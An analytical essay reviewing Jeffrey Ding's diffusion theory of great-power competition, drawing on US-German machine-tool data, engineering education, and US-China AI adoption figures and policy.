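The best machine counts compare the United States with Germany. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (2013), Ristuccia and Tooze matched official German surveys of 174 types of tool with inventories that the magazine *American Machinist* compiled from questionnaires. They found that in 1930 German metalworking had 91 per cent as many machine tools per worker as American metalworking, and that lathes were equally common in the two countries.

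Ding uses these figures to show that Germany lagged. He reports the overall gap as 10 per cent and points to much wider gaps in tools for mass production: 80 per cent for broaching machines, which cut a shape by pulling or pushing a toothed bar across the metal, and 79 per cent for honing and lapping machines, which give surfaces a fine finish. But together these machines made up less than 1 per cent of the American tools in the comparison.

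Two more common types of machine support Ding's reading better. German industry had about half as many production grinders per worker as American industry, and about half as many automatic and semi-automatic lathes. These types made up 15 per cent of the American stock. Turret lathes, which suited batches of moderate size, were almost as common in Germany as in America, and simpler lathes were more common in Germany. Counting an automatic lathe the same as a hand-operated one hides much of this difference.

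Even so, the gap in machines looks small beside the gap in output per worker. Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that American metalworking was at least twice as productive as German metalworking. By early 1945 German industry had 47 per cent more machine tools per worker than American industry but was still less productive, though it relied so heavily on half-starved forced labourers that the wartime comparison is a poor guide to technique. In their earlier paper, *The Cutting Edge of Modernity*, they concluded that mass-production machinery came to dominate American metalworking only during the Second World War.

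Germany may have been further behind at the time that matters most to Ding. Richter, in *Technology and Knowledge Transfer in the Machine Tool Industry* (2008), shows that German makers had been learning from American ones since the 1870s. Prussia bought machine tools and gauges for its armories from the Connecticut firm Pratt & Whitney in 1872, and private manufacturers followed. German toolmakers then copied the machines they bought. The editor of *American Machinist* visited one German works where someone had chipped the maker's name off every American machine and painted over the spot. According to Richter, Germany became a serious competitor in about 1910, so the similarity of 1930 could reflect decades of catching up.

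This history supports part of Ding's argument, since it shows how little a country could gain by keeping an invention to itself. It also shows that having the machines was not enough. Ding can say that American firms used them better, as his emphasis on engineering skill would lead us to expect. But if so, a count of machines is a poor measure of diffusion, and he can't rely on it only when it favours the United States.

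In a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the historian Victor Seow asks, "What counts as successful uptake, and according to whose metrics?" The German case shows why the choice of measure matters. German industry had less than half as much horsepower per hour worked as American industry in 1909, but German metalworking firms had nine tenths as many machine tools per worker as American ones in 1930. Some of the difference is due to the dates and some to the measures, and separating the two would require a series that uses one measure throughout. In his published reply, Ding agrees that the question is worth asking, then turns to the separate problem of how policymakers might recognise a general-purpose technology early.

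### Did the colleges come in time?

If skilled use made the difference, the argument depends more on the evidence about training. The American system replaced some skills and required others. A factory with good gauges needed fewer fitters who could file a part by eye, and Rosenbloom makes this substitution of machines for skilled workers one of his main themes. But the system also needed people who could design the machines, make the gauges and correct both as they wore. The turret lathe had both effects. A skilled worker set its tools in advance, and an unskilled worker could then bring each one into position by moving levers.

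Britain had plenty of workers with traditional skills. Works in Progress calls education perhaps the worst "red herring" in the debate. In 1900, apprentices' share of the industrial workforce was more than four times as large in Britain as in the United States, and enrolment in British technical classes, many held in the evening, rose from 10,000 in 1867 to 227,000 in 1896. Ding's best answer is that apprentices learned to do existing work well, while American engineers learned to redesign it. That is plausible, but his comparison of engineering student numbers does not establish it.

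American colleges came too late to start the spread of machine tools. When Congress passed the Morrill Act in 1862, Brown and Sharpe was already selling its universal milling machine. The people who first spread the new methods had learned them in workshops, like the superintendent who brought gunmakers' methods to McCormick. Even around 1900, American colleges produced only about 1,000 engineers a year. At that rate, 20 years of graduates would have equalled little more than 1 per cent of the 1.5 million workers whom Thomson counted as potential users of machine tools in 1910. Ding himself writes that the spread of machine tools did not depend on university training, a few pages before he presents the growth of engineering schools as part of the American advantage.

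The colleges could still have mattered later. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, so engineers who graduated in the 1870s and 1880s had time to influence the outcome, and one engineer could change the work of hundreds of machine operators. Ding's skill infrastructure also includes technical societies, and the Franklin Institute was active long before the Morrill Act. But colleges may have expanded because growing industries needed engineers. Maloney and Caicedo's study reduces this problem by counting engineers decades before the industrial outcome, but doesn't remove it, because engineers in 1880 may have settled where industry was already promising.

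Ding's explanation also has a problem of definition. In the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask him to specify in advance which arrangements make skill infrastructure effective, instead of inferring it from whether diffusion happened. Chemical engineering is an example. Between the world wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per capita than the United States, yet the "unit operations" approach took hold less firmly there. Ding attributes this to weak links between British colleges and industry. He may be right, but his main evidence of American strength in machine tools was the number of engineers, and a favourable number did not help Britain in chemicals.

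Ding concedes that he has not specified the arrangements. He replies that their form changed, from the night lectures of the Industrial Revolution to the computer science degrees of the late twentieth century, but their function was always to broaden and systematise the engineering knowledge a technology needs. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skill, and leaves that for others to test. But defining the arrangements by their function makes his argument harder to test. British apprenticeships and evening classes also spread engineering knowledge widely, and Ding gives no rule for judging whether they did it well enough without looking at which country pulled ahead.

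## What does the case imply for the United States and China in AI?

Ding treats AI as a new general-purpose technology and expects it to affect the balance of power as machine tools did, through wide use. On his theory, the advantage goes to the country whose ordinary businesses learn to use AI, even if the best models come from elsewhere. He thinks the United States is better placed to be that country. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he calls the contest a marathon. Many people in American national security circles see it as a sprint. As Ding describes their view in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), one country will reach artificial general intelligence within a few years and gain a permanent technological lead.

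Ding's timetable is much longer. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he argued that if AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, four decades could pass before it affects national productivity growth. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, made major advances in the 2010s, so the effect might not come until the 2050s.

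### Ding's evidence for an American lead

Ding's early evidence concerned technologies that help businesses use AI, such as cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and software over the internet. The United States led in cloud spending in 2017 and in robot density, the number of industrial robots per factory worker, in 2018. The cloud gap has lasted, and *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, put the share of Chinese businesses using the cloud at half the American share.

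Ding also compared the supply of engineers. In an interview with The Wire China, he counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He set the threshold low because his theory concerns the number of competent engineers rather than the brilliance of the best. His own example of the worker he has in mind is Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and became an expert in running automated warehouses. However, the count would miss both Yuan and his school because it still depends on published research.

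Ding also uses links between universities and companies as an indicator, since they carry knowledge from laboratories to users. He told Stanford HAI that the United States had one of the highest shares of AI papers written jointly by universities and companies. He then sorted the measures in global science and technology indexes by whether they reflect innovation or diffusion. China ranked around tenth in the world on the innovation measures and in the 40s on the diffusion measures.

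Ding accepts that China spreads some technologies quickly. Its government can build high-speed railways without waiting for them to become profitable, and cheap consumer services such as mobile payments benefit from a huge population. Industrial software is different because each firm has to decide that a subscription is worth the money, and firms in poorer provinces have less to spend. This explanation is sensible, but it relies on income rather than skill infrastructure. If income explains most of the gap, China could close much of it just by getting richer.

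### Who uses AI now

Many observers believe that China has since taken the lead in adoption. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China may be years ahead, having put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The economist Martin Chorzempa doubts this, and in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), a podcast recorded in October, he discusses why China may be less far ahead than people assume. His doubt draws partly on Ding's, since one of his sources is *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, Ding's July 2025 ChinAI article on how Chinese organisations were using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

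The available figures point in different directions, as CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, shows.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 65% | 83% |
| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
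| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

Microsoft's figures count people who use AI, whether at work or at home. Americans are more likely to use it, but the percentages imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. Chinese use may also have grown quickly since those figures were collected. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described crowds in China getting help to install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their laptops. One human resources manager hoped it would screen job applications for her.

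Surveys of businesses are harder to trust. Two surveys less than a year apart gave conflicting results on whether China leads, and even in the one that showed China well ahead, American firms were slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology. Ding told UBS that such surveys are close to meaningless, because respondents interpret "using AI" differently and embellish their answers. He would rather count job advertisements for AI skills, or the tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) that firms pay for. He also said Chinese companies are less willing to pay for subscriptions to language models, which gives Chinese AI developers less reason to invest.

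Robots are the indicator that has moved most clearly towards China. Futurism (2026) reports Stanford's finding that China is deploying industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate. But much of China's lead in the total stock comes from its larger population. China has about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people and the United States has 1.8, based on the robots in the table and the populations implied by Microsoft's figures. Ding used robot density, which is the number of robots per factory worker. The United States could still be ahead on that measure, because a larger share of Chinese people work in factories. Many factory robots also repeat fixed movements and need no AI.

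The two countries' AI companies also specialise in different fields. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers found that American firms were concentrated in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, while Chinese firms were more involved in robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). The study covered firms that make AI products, so it doesn't show how many factories or hospitals use them.

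China's government is now trying to speed up adoption through its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to embed AI in industry, services, health care and governance, according to DW. When his book came out, Ding complained that Chinese leaders had drawn the wrong lesson from past industrial revolutions and cared too much about inventing first. AI Plus makes that criticism look dated, but his doubts about central planning still apply. He argues that governments that set technical standards early often lock in technology that soon becomes obsolete, and officials under pressure to report adoption may count installations that few people use.

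American firms are adopting Chinese models. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and adapt the models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American startups and large companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customise.

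This fits Ding's theory well. The United States once gained more from other countries' inventions than some of those countries did, and it may be doing so again. The House chairs regard the practice as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They may be right about the risk, but the ban would make AI more expensive for some firms.

None of these figures measures productivity, which is what Ding's theory is about. American AI spending has already raised output. CSIS reports that GDP would have grown by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without information-processing equipment and software. But most of that growth came from building data centres. Total factor productivity excludes growth from added capital, such as a new data centre. It would include any gain from using the data centre well, but that gain may not appear until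 much later. Neither country has yet shown the broad rise in productivity that Ding found in America before the First World War.

### What Ding would have governments do

If broad use matters most, governments should train large numbers of people to adapt AI to particular businesses. Ding told UBS that the basic skill for a developer is being able to take a freely available model, train it further on an industry's data and build a prototype that fits into a company's work. He also recommends "innovation vouchers", subsidies that small and medium-sized firms can spend on help from universities, research institutes or leading companies. He would leave technical standards mainly to industry.

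Ding is especially worried about current restrictions on foreign students. He credits part of America's success against Japan to its ability to attract software engineers from all over the world, and he thinks these restrictions, together with cuts to community colleges and other education programmes, threaten that advantage. The Trump administration identifies slow adoption as a bottleneck in its AI plan, but Ding told the South China Morning Post that this was like treating a sprained ankle "while the patient is bleeding out".

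A Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026) found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, though more still arrive than leave. Scholars are a small part of the workforce Ding cares about, so the decline is more worrying for research than for ordinary engineering. He still believes the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" than China.

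Ding also criticises American policy for concentrating on keeping inventions from leaking to China. Export controls on advanced chips are the main example. He argues that controls may push China to develop its own high-end chips and to reorganise its supply chains so that later controls have less effect. These drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change national power. If it takes two years, most of them would come too late to affect the result.

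In the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner doubts that policymakers can do much with this advice, partly because they can't know in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If green technology proved more widely useful than AI, he argues, spreading it would probably require different institutions. Ding replies that patents give early clues. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, counts the technical classes covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary. Ding says that AI scores higher on such measures than biotechnology or blockchain. These measures show which technology has the widest reach, but not how much it will raise productivity. Drezner's objection is stronger against trying to pick the next general-purpose technology than against treating AI as widely applicable now.

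Drezner also points out that few politicians will spend money on a benefit that arrives decades later. Ding's answer is the workforce training in the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that supports chipmaking and research, provided the government carries it out in full. The Morrill Act is a better example. Congress passed it about four decades before American income per head overtook Britain's, but it gave the states land for colleges straight away, so its supporters didn't have to wait decades for a benefit.

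Drezner's remaining objection is that Ding leaves out politics: people harmed by new technologies may resist them. Ding accepts that diffusion has a political weakness, because its benefits are scattered across many firms, while support for a single industry has a few obvious winners. This helps explain why governments neglect diffusion, but not how they can overcome the opposition. Ding says policymakers must work that out.

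### Does China's population change the answer?

In the same set of reviews, the political scientist David Kang questions the lesson Ding draws from Japan. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it could have matched American output only by producing much more per person. China has about four times the American population, so it needs only about a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size. Kang also cites Ding's own figure that 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from rising total factor productivity, which suggests to him that China could keep catching up.

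Ding replies that he measures power by both economic size and efficiency, because a large population also requires heavy state spending on welfare and domestic security. Japan was a serious challenger by that standard. In the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. China's total output is now about 65 per cent of America's, and the country is further behind in efficiency.

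The two men are partly answering different questions. China's economy is 65 per cent the size of America's, but China has four times as many people, so its output per person is about 16 per cent of the American level. If that rose to just over 25 per cent, China would have the larger economy while remaining far less productive, and by Ding's definition no economic power transition would have taken place. But a government with an economy that size could pay for a very large army and a great deal of AI research. Ding's definition therefore suits a theory about productivity, but not every question about power.

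### Could AI break the historical pattern?

Wei and Solingen, also writing in the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, ask whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. AI might speed up AI research, which would widen an early lead. It might also do some of the engineering that adoption requires, making a shortage of engineers matter less. Milling machines could help make other machines, but people still had to design those machines and teach factory workers to use them.

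AI systems are improving fast at software work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

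Fast progress alone doesn't make a lead grow. Suppose two countries both improve at METR's rate, with the length of tasks their models can handle doubling every 3.6 months, and one is six months behind. It will stay six months behind, and its models will handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's (2^(−6/3.6) ≈ 0.31). The lead compounds only if better models let the leader improve faster than its rival.

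Google DeepMind has given mixed reports on this point. In October 2026 the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Yet in an interview published the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the pace about the same.

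A compounding lead would also have to be difficult to copy. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a republished essay, argues that a country has more reason to protect the inputs and know-how behind frontier AI if rivals can't easily copy it. German toolmakers could buy an American machine and take it apart. The spread of Qwen shows that firms can adopt a published model even more easily, but a laboratory that keeps its best model private gives competitors less to work from.

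AI may also supply engineering skill, which would challenge Ding's argument more directly. Adapting a model to a company's data and building a prototype is software work, similar to the tasks on which METR finds rapid progress. If an AI agent can do this work cheaply, a firm in Qinghai needs fewer trained engineers nearby, and America's larger supply of engineers becomes less of an advantage. The turret lathe similarly reduced the need for skilled workers, though on a smaller scale.

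Ding has given this possibility only brief attention. In ChinAI, he responds to it by citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which the AI agents operated. Ding concludes that a whole economy would take a long time to make such changes. The example shows that automation created a need for new skills, as gauges and special-purpose machines did in the armories. But three people's experience is weak evidence about an economy, and better agents may clean up their own work.

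*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) makes a stronger case for slow change because it does not depend on AI progress slowing. The authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they argue that people and organisations will still set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A program either passes its tests or fails, but a hospital that reorganises its wards around AI may need years to find out whether patients do better.

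Factories had electric motors for decades before unit drive became widespread, and owners had to buy new machines and often put up new buildings to get the full benefit. A firm that already works on computers can start using a better AI model the day it comes out. AI could therefore spread through office work much faster than electricity spread through factories, though more slowly where firms must also replace equipment. The history of electricity is a good reason not to expect instant results, but forty years is a poor estimate of how long AI will take.

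Some uses of AI could also affect the balance of power without spreading through the economy. Ding reports that the American AI company Anthropic expects armed forces to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. He replies that electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. His point is fair for armies as a whole, but a cyberattack may need only one capable model and a small team. In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) said that his argument was about long-run economic growth and applied less to other ways AI could affect national security.
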